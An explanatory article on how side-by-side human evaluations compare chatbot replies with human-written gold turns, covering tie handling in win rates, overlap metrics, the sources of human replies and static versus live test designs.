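# Comparing chatbot replies side by side with human replies: how the test is designed and where it is biased

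## What the comparison is and why it is used

An open-domain chatbot is a program that talks with people about whatever comes up, unlike one that only does a set task such as booking tables. Its developers need to know whether a new version talks better than the old one and how it compares with a person. A common way to find out is a side-by-side comparison, in which a rater reads part of a conversation and chooses between two or more possible next replies. Often a person wrote one of those replies, which is called the gold human turn. It is "gold" only because it serves as the reference, and it can still be dull, rude or wrong.

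### One item from start to finish

In this invented item, Ana tells her friend Ben that she has bought another pot of supermarket basil. Ben asks what happened to the last one, and Ana writes that it died after two weeks, like all the others, and that she doesn't know what she is doing wrong. These three turns are the context, which raters see before they judge the replies. The table shows Ben's next reply and the replies of two chatbots that were given the same three turns.

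| Label | Reply | Author (hidden from raters) |
|---|---|---|
| A | "same here lol. think they cram like 20 plants into one pot, try splitting it up" | Ben |
| B | "Oh no, how frustrating! Don't blame yourself, though. Basil only lives for about two weeks, so you did everything right. Your kitchen must smell wonderful!" | Chatbot 1 |
| C | "Maybe it needs more light. Where do you keep it?" | Chatbot 2 |

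An evaluator might ask raters, "Which reply is better?" Most tests show two replies at a time, and the rater votes for one or, if allowed, for a tie. Of the three replies here, Ben's is sound but curt. Reply B is the warmest, but it is false, since a basil plant lives for months. Reply C makes few definite claims and keeps the conversation going. Which one wins depends on what raters take "better" to mean and whether they know how long basil lives.

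A full test repeats this a few hundred times or more. The evaluator takes recorded conversations and cuts each one off at some point. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, cut 1,000 everyday English dialogues at every possible turn. This gave them 6,740 contexts, each with the original next turn as its reference. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, is more selective. It has 280 contexts from moments when the person seeking help shows distress or explicitly asks for help, plus 20 in which a language model rewrote that person's turns to make them hostile.

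Each chatbot then writes a reply to each context. The evaluator removes the names and shuffles the order so that raters cannot vote for a favourite or identify the human reply by its position. *ChatEval* (Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues, 2019) presents a public tool for this stage. The rater reads the prompt and two replies, then picks the better one or declares a tie. If the replies match word for word, the software records a tie without asking a rater. With three crowd workers per prompt, a test of 200 prompts yields 600 votes, which cost $7.20 in total at the time. The low price probably explains much of the method's popularity.

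The question can name a criterion for raters to judge, such as relevance, humanness or accuracy, instead of asking which reply is "better". Researchers have never agreed on a list of criteria. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, reviewed 20 papers on chatbots and found 21 differently named criteria, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Practice still varies. The raters in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) voted "1", "2" or "tie" on each of five criteria, including which reply better identifies the other person's emotions and needs. The raters in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025) were asked only which speaker they would rather talk to.

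What remains is to count. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons that it wins, which sounds simple until there are ties. In the human-against-model comparisons of *HEART*, raters chose the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the human's 35.8% of the time, and 17.4% of the comparisons were ties. (The paper's methods section describes a forced choice with no ties allowed, so it is unclear how these arose.) Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, give two formulas:

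- with ties left in the total, wins / (wins + losses + ties), the models' win rate is 46.8%;
- with ties dropped, wins / (wins + losses), it is 56.7%.

Other evaluators count a tie as half a win for each side, which gives 55.5%. The same votes can therefore be correctly reported as "the models won less than half the time" or "the models won 57% of the time", so a win rate means little unless the reader knows how ties were counted. This matters more when there are many ties, and people may declare ties more readily than automatic judges do. In *Mem-PAL* (2025), two students compared 80 pairs of dialogues and declared more ties than the language model that judged dialogues under similar instructions.

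### Why people do the judging

It would be cheaper still to have a program count the words each chatbot reply shares with the gold turn. Translation researchers have long used a score called BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences a candidate text has in common with a reference. This is reasonable for translation because two good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other, but two good replies to Ana need not be alike. Reply C shares one word with Ben's reply ("it"), and reply B shares none. Both therefore score close to zero, even though one is a sensible question and the other is a false claim about basil.

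A single context can have many acceptable replies, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. Gupta and colleagues illustrate it with an emergency call in which someone reports a break-in. The recorded reply is a question about when it happened, but asking whether anyone is hurt or promising to send someone would be just as good. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests going to see a film. In the recorded reply, the other friend declines and proposes something active. The chatbot instead responds with delight and mentions a new film about Turing, which is a good reply but has a BLEU score of 0.

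Liu and colleagues also measured how bad the problem is by checking whether chatbot replies with higher overlap scores got higher ratings from people. On Twitter conversations, the best of these scores, a version of BLEU, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement on the order and 0 is none. On technical chat about the Ubuntu operating system, the same score had a correlation of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no correlation. When the raters were split at random into two groups, the correlation between the groups' ratings was about 0.95 for both kinds of conversation. Part of the problem was that BLEU scores were more sensitive to length than people were. On Twitter, replies that differed in length from the reference by six words or more got clearly lower BLEU scores than replies closer to its length, but people's ratings showed no real difference.

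Gupta and colleagues collected four extra human replies for each context and showed that more references improve overlap scores. But nobody can write down every good answer to Ana. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) calls it impractical to choose any finite set of correct replies for open-domain chat. A human rater doesn't need such a set, because she can read the context and judge any reply.

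Language models can now judge these comparisons too, and many evaluators use them alongside people. In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, GPT-5.2 voted using the same five criteria as the human raters. In *HEART*, model judges agreed with human raters in 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (79.5%). Where the human raters had no clear consensus, the models' agreement with them fell to 61.3%. Researchers still check automatic votes against human ones.

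### An early example

Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, ran the test in nearly its present form when chatbots were far weaker. One method at the time treated conversation as translation, "translating" a tweet into a reply. Sordoni and colleagues tested whether a neural network that also used the tweet before that one would do better. For 2,114 Twitter exchanges, crowd workers saw the two earlier tweets and two candidate replies, with the replies in random order, and answered "Which is better?" Five people judged each pair, except that identical replies were not shown to them and counted as 0.5.

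The strongest version of the new network beat the best translation-style system by 1.5 points. The replies people had tweeted beat the same system by 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 12.4 to 14.8). The human reply, or gold turn, is most useful here because it shows that the network's lead, which is hard to interpret alone, is small by comparison. The human lead is also smaller than one might expect, given that the strongest version of the network produced lines such as "it's too hot for you to get up to honey". Careless voting would shrink a gap like this, and so would human tweets that make little sense to a stranger.

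Sordoni and colleagues also measured word overlap. They collected several acceptable replies for each exchange and scored one human reply against the rest. The human replies got a BLEU score of 6.08 out of 100, so even people's replies to the same message shared little wording. BLEU still ranked them above the translation-style system, which got 3.21, and randomly chosen tweets, which got 0.33. In all seven pairings that raters judged, the side with more votes also had the higher BLEU score. This is compatible with the findings of Liu and colleagues, who asked whether overlap can grade a single reply. In Sordoni's study, overlap could at least rank systems when averaged over two thousand exchanges with several references each, though the systems' builders had tuned them to score well on BLEU.

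### The human reply as opponent and as one entry among many

That study paired the human reply directly with a system's reply. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses a version of the same design. A language model was given only one side of a recorded conversation and filled in the missing turns, and raters compared its guesses with what the other person had said. Raters saw no difference in quality for conversations with a practical task, and often preferred the guess for casual conversation. The model had some help, because it was given the length of the missing turn and what came after it. This kind of test measures only how often these raters prefer this system's replies to these human replies.

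Human replies can also be ranked as one more contestant among the chatbots. In 2020, Lee and colleagues did this with ten chatbots, comparing them pair by pair with each other and with human-written replies. On one set of 200 prompts, Facebook's chatbot Blender beat the most opponents, two sets of human replies came second and third, and Microsoft's DialoGPT came fourth. Two statistical methods for turning the same pairwise votes into a ranking put Blender fourth and fifth, so its first place did not mean that it talked better than people. The human's rank also depends on who else takes part, at least when the evaluator only counts wins, because adding five weak chatbots makes every decent contestant look better.

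*HEART* uses both designs. It reports head-to-head percentages and a table of Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The "Best Human" entry is rated 1510, with eight models above it and eight below. The company Hippocratic AI helped produce the benchmark, and its own model ranks second.

### Recorded conversations and live ones

All the tests described so far are static, meaning that raters judge replies within a conversation recorded earlier. In an interactive test, the rater or another person talks with the chatbot before the replies are judged. Of the 20 papers that Finch and Choi surveyed, 16 used static tests and 2 used interactive ones.

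In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) ran both a static and an interactive test of Google's chatbot Meena. The static test used 1,477 fixed contexts of one to three turns. The interactive test used 100 free conversations per chatbot, each at least 14 turns long. Crowd workers judged replies individually rather than in pairs, marking each one as sensible or not and specific or not. The researchers then averaged the two percentages. In conversation, people scored 86% and the full version of Meena scored 79%.

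The static test is limited because the chatbot contributes only the last turn, so evaluators can't see whether it would contradict itself two turns later. However, every system answers exactly the same contexts, so an evaluator can compare replies pair by pair and needs fewer votes to detect a difference. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that needed thousands of live conversations to find statistically reliable differences. A live conversation also has no ready-made gold turn to compare with the chatbot's reply, because the chatbot has replaced the person who would have written it.

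### How this differs from a Turing test

Comparing human and machine replies side by side brings to mind the game that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question of whether machines can think. In its first form, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asks what happens when a machine takes the man's place. In modern versions, the interrogator has to identify the human.

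Chatbots now do well in these comparisons. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment in which people chatted with a person and a language model at the same time. GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of games when instructed to play a particular human character. Without those instructions, it did so in 36%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish in which the judges' final answer was right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16, and undecided in 3.

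A Turing test has a correct answer, and the quality of the replies matters only as a clue to it. A side-by-side comparison usually asks which reply the rater prefers, and a rater who suspects that a machine wrote one of them can still vote for it. The two tests can therefore favor different replies. Ben Bergen, one of the UC San Diego researchers, says that the models passed because they made mistakes like a human would, but a reply with such mistakes may well lose when raters are asked which reply is more helpful. Adiwardana and colleagues told their judges in advance that they were talking to a chatbot so that the judges would not concentrate on deception.

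Side-by-side comparison is closer to a Turing test when raters judge which reply sounds more human. *Spot The Bot* (2020), an evaluation method that scores chatbots on how well they imitate human behaviour, acknowledges its resemblance to the Turing test. But raters comparing two replies read a fixed text, so they can't ask trick questions as a Turing test interrogator can.

### Where bias can enter

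Almost every part of the basil item could have been different. Ben was a friend typing quickly, and a paid stranger with a minute to think would have written a different gold turn for the chatbot to beat. The evaluator showed three turns of context but could have shown one or thirty, asked which reply was "better" rather than "friendlier" or "more accurate", and decided whether to allow a tie. One reply had to appear first on the screen, and one could have been labelled "human". The replies differ in length, punctuation and warmth as well as in content. Nobody told the rater how long basil lives or asked her to look it up. She might be a gardener, a student, or someone rating hundreds of items for a cent each. After the voting, someone also has to choose a formula for combining the votes.

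## Where the human reply comes from and what it means to beat it

The human reply used as the gold turn can come from several kinds of source. Ben wrote his reply about the basil for Ana, not knowing that strangers would later compare it with a chatbot's. A paid crowd worker would have known nothing about her. A scriptwriter would have decided beforehand what Ana says next and written Ben's line to lead up to it. On a gardening forum, forty people might have answered, and readers would have voted one answer to the top. A chatbot may well beat one of these replies and lose to another, and a paper could report either result as a comparison with "the human".

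### Ordinary forum comments

DialoGPT, the Microsoft chatbot that came fourth in the ranking by Lee and colleagues, was trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared the model's replies with real Reddit comments in 2,000 contexts. Three crowd workers judged each pair on three questions: which reply was more relevant to the turn before it, which was more informative, and which was more likely to come from a human. They could also give a neutral answer. This produced 6,000 votes per question.

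The test compared two versions of DialoGPT with the human comments. The plain version wrote one reply. The re-ranked version wrote 16 and kept the one from which a second model could best predict the original message. This step filters out bland replies such as "I don't know", which could follow almost any message.

| Question | Plain version / human / neutral | Re-ranked version / human / neutral |
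|---|---|---|
| More relevant | 45% / 47% / 9% | 48% / 43% / 9% |
| More informative | 45% / 51% / 4% | 50% / 46% / 4% |
| More likely human | 45% / 50% / 4% | 50% / 46% / 4% |

The human comments beat the plain version and lost to the re-ranked version on every question, though the margins are small enough that their statistical treatment matters. The comparison with the re-ranked version was also uneven, because DialoGPT had 16 attempts and a filter, while the human reply was a single comment that nobody had picked for its quality. A more even test would collect 16 human comments on the same message and filter them by the same rule.

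Zhang and colleagues had not expected the re-ranked version to win. They thought it probably won because many of the real comments were erratic or idiosyncratic, or relied on internet memes that the judges didn't know. One judge protested that "I was today years old when I realized this" did not seem human. The phrase is a stock way of admitting that you have only just learned something. The commenter was writing for regular Reddit readers, who know it, but a crowd worker who has never seen it reads it as a broken sentence.

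### Why a chatbot's reply may sit in the middle

Zhang and colleagues also offered a more general explanation, which they first developed for automatic scores. For each of 2,208 Reddit contexts with six human replies, they set one reply aside to represent human performance and measured how much wording it shared with the other five. These human replies got a BLEU score of 3.13 out of 100. A version of DialoGPT that searches for the most probable reply got 6.05, so by this measure its replies were closer to the human replies than another human reply was.

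We can represent every possible reply to a message as a point on a map, with similar meanings close together. People's replies scatter across the map. Training pushes a model towards the most likely reply, which presumably lies near the centre of the scatter. If σ² is the average squared distance between a human reply and the centre, then a reply exactly at the centre is, on average, a squared distance of σ² from a human reply, while two human replies chosen independently are, on average, a squared distance of 2σ² apart. The central reply therefore looks closer to "what people say" than a real person's reply does, even if nobody would have written it.

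In the basil conversation, most people would probably offer some sympathy and a guess about light or water. Chatbot 2's "Maybe it needs more light. Where do you keep it?" is close to that typical reply. Ben's remark about twenty plants in one pot is less typical and more useful.

Comparing each reply with its closest reference, rather than with a single one, should help people more than models, because an unusual reply then needs only one similar reference to score well. Gupta and colleagues, who collected four extra human replies for each context, scored replies this way. With one reference, three of their four chatbots beat the human replies on a version of BLEU that counts single words and word pairs. With several, the human score rose from 0.051 to 0.164 and the best chatbot reached only 0.106. Part of that rise may have a simpler cause. Each worker wrote four replies to the same context,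 so the "human" reply was competing on its resemblance to other replies by the same person. (The workers had been told to make their replies diverse, which would push the other way.)

A simple chatbot still scored slightly higher than people on two measures that compare meanings rather than exact words (0.619 to 0.613 and 0.765 to 0.756). These measures come closest to distance on the map, so this is roughly what we would expect from the argument. Extra references don't always restore the human lead either, since DialoGPT outscored people on its overlap test with five references.

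Raters don't measure how close a reply is to other people's replies, so the central reply wins votes only if raters also like typical replies. There is some evidence that they do. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that people who rate text for AI training systematically favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major reason chatbots lose variety when developers train them on such ratings.

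The DialoGPT votes show that the preference has limits. The version that searched for the most probable reply had some of the best overlap scores, but raters judged the plain version more relevant by 50% to 40%. They also preferred the re-ranked version, which penalized blandness, to the plain one by 52% to 40%. These votes fit earlier work, cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a paper on how predictable models' writing is, in which the quality of generated text fell when the text was either very probable or very improbable. A chatbot probably gains over ordinary comments by avoiding replies that a stranger can't follow, and loses that advantage if its replies become too predictable. The advantage may well have grown since 2019, because *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also finds that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes its writing more predictable.

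### Transcribed speech

Spoken conversation is even harder to judge on paper. *Reading Between the Lines*, the study in which a language model filled in one speaker's missing turns, used written conversations from DailyDialog and spoken ones from Candor. DailyDialog is a collection of everyday dialogues, often composed for people learning English. Candor consists of transcripts of unscripted video chats, with many interruptions and one-word answers. Its conversations average 426 turns, compared with 8 in DailyDialog.

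Sixteen volunteers read the turn before the gap and the turn after it, then chose which of two candidates fitted better. They could call a tie but were told to do so sparingly. In the table, an item counts for one side only if a clear majority of its judges chose that side.

| Gold turns and model | Model's turn | True turn | Tie | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 28% | 20% | 20% |
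| DailyDialog, small fine-tuned Llama | 8% | 68% | 20% | 4% |
| Candor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.2% | 11.0% | 25.6% | 23.2% |

The DailyDialog result for Claude, 32% against 28%, is effectively a draw, because with 25 items it means eight against seven. On Candor, Claude's turn won more than three times as often as the human speaker's actual turn. This needs explaining, because the speakers knew what they were talking about and Claude had to guess.

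One explanation for a judge preferring Claude's guess to the true turn is that the judge sees only three turns. Suppose Ben told Ana about his neighbour Joan's greenhouse an hour ago and now says "Joan's would do it". Ana understands him, but a judge who sees only the neighbouring turns has never heard of Joan, so the true turn looks like a mistake. In the Candor conversations, Claude had read all of the other speaker's earlier turns but none of the missing speaker's, so it had less shared history to refer to and its guesses were more likely to make sense on their own.

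Claude had also seen the turn that followed the gap. If Ana's next message is "ok, getting a knife", a model can infer that Ben suggested dividing the plant, whereas Ben had to speak before she answered. The true turn normally has an advantage because the next turn responds to it, but showing the model that next turn removes much of the advantage. In a video chat where people change the subject and talk over each other, the next turn may not respond to the true one, and then a guess written to bridge the gap can fit better than what the person said.

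This second effect can be roughly estimated. GPT-4o, as an automatic judge, scored from 1 to 5 how well Claude's guesses fitted their context. On DailyDialog, showing Claude the next turn raised the average from 3.32 to 3.60. On Candor, it made no improvement (1.94 without, 1.82 with). Telling Claude how long the missing turn was did help on Candor, raising the score to 2.48, perhaps because a very short gap needs little more than "yeah". So seeing the next turn probably doesn't explain the Candor result, although human judges might have rewarded it more than GPT-4o did.

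With both hints, Claude's guesses on Candor still scored only 2.43 out of 5. People preferred them anyway, which suggests that the true turns looked even worse on the page. The way the data was prepared contributed to this. To imitate a recording of one speaker, the researchers deleted whatever the other speaker said while the first was talking, so a true turn could lack part of what the person had said. The judges were also told to read "xxxx", Claude's placeholder for names and numbers it couldn't know, as an ordinary word, so Claude could refer to a restaurant by name without knowing the name of one.

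### Replies written for pay

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by paying people to write the human replies. These need not be worse than the original replies. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, crowd workers rated replies to 100 contexts and found 95% of the original DailyDialog replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 92% of the newly written ones. But people had composed the DailyDialog originals too, so the study compared two kinds of prepared text. "Appropriate" is also a low standard, and a reply can meet it and still lose a side-by-side comparison.

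Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared paid writers with stronger models. In their scenarios, one character gives another feedback on a performance, such as a presentation that went badly. The instructions either said the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both, or gave no goal. Zhao and Hawkins collected replies from 156 crowd workers and from three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), and told the models to keep theirs short. Another 156 people then chose between a human reply and a model's, with no ties allowed, and picked the model's 66% of the time.

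The models' lead was largest when the goal was to be informative (72%) and smallest when the instructions gave no goal (58%). The models also followed the goals more closely. When raters compared a reply written for the right goal with one written for a different goal, they picked the right one about 66% of the time if people had written both and 75% of the time if models had. A good part of the models' lead may therefore have come from following instructions better. The crowd workers were paid to answer an imaginary acquaintance in several scenarios in a row, and they had no friendship to lose if a reply was clumsy.

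### Scripted replies

Human replies did much better when they were scripted. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, used a training program in which the user practises negotiating with a simulated software supplier. They took 23 of the supplier's scripted lines and had a language model write an alternative to each. Thirty-eight participants, each of whom saw about half of the conversation, chose the line that fitted better. The scripted line won on 20 of the 23 turns. Support for the model's line ranged from 5% to 68%.

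This is the reverse of the Candor result, and one obvious reason is the model. It was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, small for 2025, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 90 of the company's scenarios and told to write no more than one sentence. Some of its lines were very weak. In one, the customer complains about a missing feature and the supplier suggests buying it from a different provider. The DailyDialog results also show that the choice of model can matter a lot, since the true turns there easily beat a small Llama but only tied with Claude. Lu and colleagues grant that a stronger model might cope better with a long conversation. They repeated the comparison on three more scenarios, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, and the scripted lines won again. This extends the result to other scripts but not to other models, because the same fine-tuned Llama wrote the alternatives.

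The script was also hard to beat because its author controlled both sides of the conversation and knew what the supplier would eventually concede. On the twelfth turn, the customer asks for compensation. The scripted supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks, while the model's supplier replies that it can't give discounts. The customer's next line, already fixed by the script, expresses appreciation for "the suggestion", which fits the scripted offer but not the model's refusal. The model had seen that line, just as Claude had in the missing-turn study, but failed to use the hint, and it got 5% on this turn. It did best on a turn where its supplier offered a smaller price increase than the script did (15% instead of 16%), which may be why participants liked it.

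People had also written the entire conversation history, and the conversation followed that script whatever the model proposed. A bad line from the model on turn 8 therefore had no effect on turn 9. But the model always had to continue in somebody else's voice, while each scripted line followed earlier lines by the same writer.

That may explain a pattern in the separate ratings that participants gave each line afterwards. Lu and colleagues describe the model's replies as degrading over the conversation. In their fitted results for overall quality, however, the scripted lines gained 0.027 points per turn on a five-point scale, and the model's trend was 0.029 lower, or −0.002. The model's lines therefore stayed about the same while the script improved. The side-by-side votes showed no reliable trend.

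The study can't separate these explanations, because it used only one model and only scripted histories. The model's weakness is probably the largest factor, since many of its losing replies are plain blunders. Running a current model on the same 23 turns would be an easy way to check.

### Replies that readers voted to the top

Forum votes can supply human replies that are both spontaneous and selected. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) used 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit community where people ask for help with self-discipline. It compared four replies to each post: the comment with the highest score, a comment at the 90th percentile of scores in the same thread, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, coaching and human resources, and didn't know where the replies came from. Each rater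 read two posts, rated all four replies to each, and then ranked them.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ranked clearly above both kinds of human comment. Their lead grew when raters had to imagine the person following the advice for several months. The two models ranked about equally overall, though GPT-4o got slightly better ratings on nearly every quality. Raters preferred the models' replies even though they flagged them as AI-generated far more often than the human ones.

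The top comment beat the 90th-percentile comment on every rated quality, so comparing AI with only the weaker comment would have made its win look bigger. Kumar and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 20 posts from November 2025, which were too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data. On a seven-point scale for likely effectiveness, the 90th-percentile comments averaged 4.07, the top comments 4.73 and GPT-4o's replies 5.98. Using the top-voted comments instead of the 90th-percentile ones narrowed the gap with GPT-4o by about a third. Three of the researchers gave these ratings themselves, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures.

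Still, a top-voted comment is not necessarily the best answer a person could write. One man wrote that he was 31, had no job and hardly any friends, and that fitness was the one thing going well. The top comment was a single sentence telling him to become a fitness instructor. GPT-4o answered with a five-point plan covering goals, new interests, routine, old friends and therapy. Forum readers can upvote a comment for one good idea because other comments in the thread cover other points. The raters saw the comment without the rest of the thread and had to say whether it "thoroughly addresses the problem". GPT-4o also had instructions to act as an empathetic, knowledgeable mentor and give practical advice, which the commenter did not have.

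A second experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that the ideas in the human comments were often sound. GPT-5 filled gaps in 25 top comments while keeping each commenter's voice, and also filled gaps in GPT-4o's replies to the same posts. Another 49 raters ranked the expanded human comments first overall and the expanded GPT-4o replies first for long-term benefit. The expanded comments averaged 317 words, up from 113, so the raters may have rewarded the additions as much as the original ideas. When GPT-5 could make only small changes that earlier raters had asked for, the human comments stayed at about 120 words and came last in both rankings.

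### What "better than human" can mean

In all these comparisons, the chatbot's reply was judged against one that a person had written for a particular purpose, which was seldom to win the vote. What a win means depends on the kind of human reply the chatbot was compared with.

| Gold turn | What a winning chatbot has beaten | What would make the win more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forum comment | A remark to a community that shares its own jokes and references | Raters who belong to that community |
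| Transcribed speech | A written trace of talk, without the voice and usually without the history | Recordings, and more of the conversation |
| Crowd worker's reply | A stranger's answer to an imagined situation | Writers with experience, time and a reason to care |
| Scripted line | A prepared line whose author knew what came next | A conversation that the scriptwriter did not plan |
| Top-voted comment | The comment that forum readers liked best among those posted | A human answer written to stand alone, with the same instructions as the chatbot |

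A chatbot's win is hardest to dismiss when the human reply comes from a good script, because someone wrote that line with care and for that exact place in the conversation, and easiest to dismiss when it comes from a raw transcript. Neither win shows that the chatbot's reply is true, since a human reply from any source can contain false statements.

Which human reply to use depends on the claim. If the claim is that Ana would do better to ask a chatbot than to post on a gardening forum, the chatbot should be compared with the forum's answers, including their memes and typing errors, because those are what she would get. The top-voted answer is a fair choice only if she would wait for the votes to come in. If the claim is that a chatbot gives better advice about basil than people can, the human reply should come from someone who knows about basil, has read the whole conversation and is trying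 to help. The re-ranked DialoGPT beat single comments that nobody had selected, rather than either of these kinds of reply, and the judges sometimes didn't understand the jokes in the comments.

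## How much conversation is shown and judged

Chatbot 2 ended its reply to Ana by asking where she keeps the basil. If its next five replies also end with a question, Ana will start to feel interviewed. A rater who judges only this reply can't know whether that will happen. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much conversation each vote should cover, and there are three common choices.

| What the rater votes on | What the rater sees | What stays hidden |
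|---|---|---|
| One reply in a recorded conversation | Earlier turns by other speakers, then the candidate replies | Repetition, self-contradiction, and how the other person would have reacted |
| One reply at each turn of a live chat | The rater's own conversation so far and two candidates for the next turn | How either chatbot would have done alone, because the conversation mixes replies from both |
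| Two whole conversations | Both transcripts from start to finish | Which turn decided the vote, and slips that a reader skims over |

### One reply in a recorded conversation

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) used the static design to test models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Professional scriptwriters wrote conversations about everyday matters such as choosing a phone or following a recipe, averaging about 11 turns. At each turn, the researchers withheld the writer's next line and had the models write their own. Five raters read the conversation so far, the writer's line and one model's line. They judged how similar the two lines were in content and style, and whether the model's line was a reasonable continuation.

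All the models scored nearly the same for reasonableness, although years of progress separate GPT-3.5 from GPT-5. A single line in an everyday conversation gives a model few chances to make a mistake. Raters could also only answer yes or no, which probably contributed. Subasic and colleagues had considered asking which line was more reasonable, but raters in their pilot studies struggled to rank two reasonable lines consistently.

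A static test also stops at the judged reply, so it doesn't show what happens next. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 cases from sessions in which users of a Chinese AI assistant had given negative feedback. In 39.7% of these cases, the user had tried to get the conversation back on track. A static test would count the bad reply but not the user's effort to repair it. To see more of what follows, Hong and colleagues have a language model play the user and continue the conversation.

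### The effect of a history that someone else wrote

In a static test, like the one in the role-play study by Lu and colleagues, every chatbot has to continue a conversation it did not shape. Chatbot 2 might have asked Ana about light as soon as she mentioned the new pot, but it has to continue from a recording in which Ben asks about the old one. Good earlier turns can help a weak chatbot by giving it a tone to copy, while a strong chatbot can be left working around a mistake it didn't make.

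Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) measured part of this effect in *TurnWise*, using GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of people. They took single requests from an existing benchmark and put up to seven related exchanges before each. The final request still made sense alone, so a model could answer it with and without the earlier conversation. GPT-5 Chat's answer with the conversation beat its answer without it only 40.2% of the time, and GPT-5.2's did so 47.6% of the time. Only one of the ten models, the small Qwen 3 8B, did better with the conversation.

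The size of the loss varied between models. When Graf and colleagues measured models against answers from an older GPT-4, GPT-5 Chat led GPT-4.1 by 5.1 points on single requests but by 1.0 point when a conversation came first. Rankings based on isolated prompts may therefore be a poor guide to rankings based on conversations.

The older GPT-4 had also written the assistant's earlier turns for every model. When the researchers replaced those turns with weaker ones by GPT-3.5, the scores of six versions of one small model changed by at most 2 points. This is reassuring, but the final requests did not depend on the earlier answers, so a poor history could do little harm. A poor history probably matters more in a conversation like Ana and Ben's, where "try splitting it up" makes no sense without the turns before it.

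### Three ways to compare chatbots in live conversation

In a live test with a vote at every turn, the rater is also the person talking. She types a message, sees a reply from each of two chatbots and picks one. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, and both chatbots continue from there. She knows what she meant by her messages, so she notices at once when a reply ignores them. But each chatbot has to stay consistent with things the other one said. If one chatbot wins a turn by claiming to have a garden, the other has to keep up that claim, so the test can't measure how consistent either would have been alone.

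*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) covered 28 models and 23,404 participants. Each participant chatted with two unnamed models side by side, sent every message to both, and compared them at the end. Petrova and colleagues used shared messages because, in separate conversations, a brief answer and a long tutorial invite different follow-up questions, and the vote then partly reflects those questions. The drawback is that each message has to fit both conversations. If one model asks a participant where she keeps her basil and the other asks how often she waters it, "on the windowsill" answers only the first. The conversations were also fairly short, with a median of six turns, so faults that build slowly, such as repetition, had little time to appear.

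An evaluator can instead let the two conversations develop separately and show the finished transcripts to a rater who took part in neither, as in the ACUTE-EVAL method. The transcripts show any repetition or contradiction, but the rater has to read closely to notice it. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, contains human preferences about both single turns and whole conversations.

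### Five methods tried on the same chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested how well different methods tell chatbots apart. They compared the standard version of Facebook's Blender with three others:

- the same model without a rule that forced it to write replies of a minimum length;
- a model about one-thirtieth of the size;
- a model of the same size that had learned only from Reddit, without the extra training on two-person conversations.

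Crowd workers chatted with the models for six turns each, always starting with "Hi!". In the per-turn pairwise method, they chose between two replies after every message. In the whole-conversation method, workers read two finished chats and chose a speaker. A cheaper variant used self-chat, in which a model plays both sides. In the two single-model methods, a worker talked with one chatbot, marked each of its replies, and rated it from 1 to 5 at the end.

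The three questions were about preference, humanness and interestingness. The per-turn version of the preference question was "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" The table gives standard Blender's win rates on the preference question.

| Method | Against the version without a minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against the Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
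| Pairwise, every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Pairwise, whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Pairwise, self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Single model, every turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Single model, final rating | 58% | 60% | 71% |

A different method worked best for each pair of models. Voting at every turn was best at exposing the Reddit-only model. The gap between methods was even wider for humanness, where standard Blender won 93% with voting at every turn and 54% when workers read whole conversations. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to the person who has just written the message than to someone reading a transcript. The difference in reply length was clearest when workers saw both models side by side. The difference in model size was hard to detect with any method, though final ratings of single models did slightly better than the rest.

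No method was best in every comparison, and mixing per-turn and whole-conversation votes was only a compromise. The researchers acknowledge that three pairs are too few to support a general rule about which method suits which kind of difference.

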